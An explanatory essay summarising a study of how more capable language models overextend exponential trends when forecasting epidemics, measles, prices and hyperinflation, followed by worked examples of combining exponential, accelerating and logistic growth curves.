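Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), of the Forecasting Research Institute, tested what happens when forecasters become better at recognising a growth curve. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, they asked up to 30 language models to forecast series of numbers and checked whether models ranked higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index forecast better.

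Each model gave five values for every forecast, ranging from its 10th percentile to its 90th. The researchers scored the whole range, so a model lost points for putting probability far from the actual outcome. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which would be +1 if more capable models always did better and −1 if they always did worse.

The first series came from 50 simulated epidemics. The models received 60 steps of rising, unlabelled case numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. In every epidemic, a public health measure later cut transmission and cases fell. More capable models forecast clearly worse (correlation −0.62). In a control experiment, where the series rose in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models forecast better (correlation +0.61). The problem therefore required both fast growth and a break.

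The more capable models detected the exponential trend and extended it. Their lowest values hardly differed from those of weaker models, but their highest values rose with the curve. If the true outcome is 1,000 cases, the scoring rule gives a 90% value of 10,000 a penalty of 900 and a 90% value of one million a penalty of 99,900. The weaker models partly avoided such large penalties because they were worse at detecting the trend.

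Measles data test trend lines more fairly than simulated epidemics that always break from the trend. Merrill and colleagues used weekly cases from all 1,339 seasons with adequate data in American states from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. The models received 12 weeks of data from the early rise. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64), had no advantage at eight weeks, and did worse at 16 and 20 weeks (−0.42 and −0.41). Extending the curve worked well while the trend continued. The researchers found no such reversal for influenza, which grew less explosively.

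Telling the models the subject sometimes helped. Naming the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series in the prompt raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject also removed the reversal for American house prices before the 2008 crash and weakened it for measles and the simulated epidemics. It made no difference for countries with hyperinflation, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. One model, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

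A forecaster can therefore know what might end a trend and still fail to adjust the forecast for it. How much modelling a process is likely to help depends on whether the model changes the forecast, particularly its upper end.

The result also depends on the scoring. Many forecasting tests cover only whether a quantity will pass some threshold. In a simulated strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on these questions (+0.45) but worse when they had to forecast the full range of values a quantity might take many turns ahead (−0.42). A yes-or-no score is the same for a forecast that is ten times too high and one that is a thousand times too high, if both give the same probability of passing the threshold. Someone who used that score to choose a model for planning hospital beds, where the size of the error matters, would have chosen the wrong one.

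The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their trends had broken, so these series don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Models also differ in many ways besides capability, so the researchers compared four versions of Llama 3.1. They found that both greater size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the errors on breaking series worse. The correlations compare models only with each other, so they don't show that any model did worse than a simple rule.

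### Combining the forecasts

Neither method is always better, so a forecaster can use both. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and write that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best, and that it is still unclear whether newer hybrid methods beat the traditional ones. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size, averaging them reduces the error by about 29% when the errors are independent, and not at all when they are always the same. Combining Moore's law with Wright's therefore helps little, while combining a trend line with a model that fails for different reasons may help a lot.

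Suppose a hypothetical measure is now doubling every four months. One forecaster expects exponential growth. Another expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before. A third expects a logistic curve that starts at the same growth rate and has a ceiling at eight times today's value. The table shows how many months the measure would take to reach various multiples of today's value under each forecast.

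| Target | Exponential | Doublings 10% shorter each time | Ceiling at eight times today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 times | 8.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 10 times | 13.3 | 11.8 | Never |
| 1,000 times | 39.9 | 26.0 | Never |

For a fourfold rise, the choice of curve hardly matters. For a tenfold rise, the first two curves differ by six weeks, which is less than the effect of an ordinary error in the doubling time. If the doubling time could be three to five months, the exponential reaches ten times today's level in 10 to 17 months. The ceiling is the only assumption about the curve's shape that changes the answer much. For a thousandfold rise, the first two curves are 14 months apart, so a forecaster also has to judge whether growth will accelerate.

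Suppose the forecaster gives the exponential a weight of 50%, the accelerating curve 25% and the ceiling 25%. If the doubling times are exact, the chance of having reached ten times today's level is 25% after 12 months and 75% after 14. The chance of having reached a thousand times today's level is 25% after 27 months and 75% after 40. Each level has a 25% chance of never being reached.

Suppose the forecaster swaps the weights of the first two curves. The chance of a tenfold rise within 14 months is still 75%, but the chance of a thousandfold rise within 27 months doubles to 50%. If the forecaster instead raises the ceiling's weight to 50% and lowers the exponential's to 25%, the chance of ever reaching either target falls to 50%.

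Forecasters should average the probabilities rather than the curves. After 36 months, the exponential curve is at 512 times today's level, the accelerating curve at about 3.8 million times and the logistic curve at just under eight times. Their weighted average is about 950,000 times, which isn't close to any of the three and comes almost entirely from the accelerating curve, which has a weight of 25%. The weighted median is 512 times. Averaging the dates when the curves reach the target doesn't work either, because one curve never reaches it.

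New data change the weights faster when the measurements are more accurate. After eight months, the exponential predicts 4.0 times today's level, the accelerating curve 4.3 times and the curve with a ceiling 3.3 times. Suppose the measured value is 4.2. If the typical error is 10%, Bayes' rule cuts the weight of the ceiling curve from 25% to about 2%, but the exponential remains nearly twice as likely as the accelerating curve. If the 95% range of the measurement runs from half to twice the true value, the weight of the ceiling curve falls only to 21%.

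The weighting must therefore be based mostly on something other than the recent data. Backtests support giving the plain exponential a good share of the weight. Lindy's law gives a starting estimate of the chance that the trend changes. For a seven-year-old trend, the estimate is 14% within 13.3 months and 32% within 40 months, so the exponential deserves less weight for the more distant target. Evidence about the process, such as a physical limit or a strengthening feedback loop, can then replace these defaults.

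The choice of curve matters more to some people than to others. Someone whose plans depend only on a fourfold rise can use any of the three. Someone who needs a year to prepare for a thousandfold rise would have to start by month 14 on the accelerating curve, but could wait until month 28 on the exponential. On the curve with a ceiling, they wouldn't need to prepare at all. How early they should start depends on how bad a year of unnecessary preparation would be compared with being a year late.
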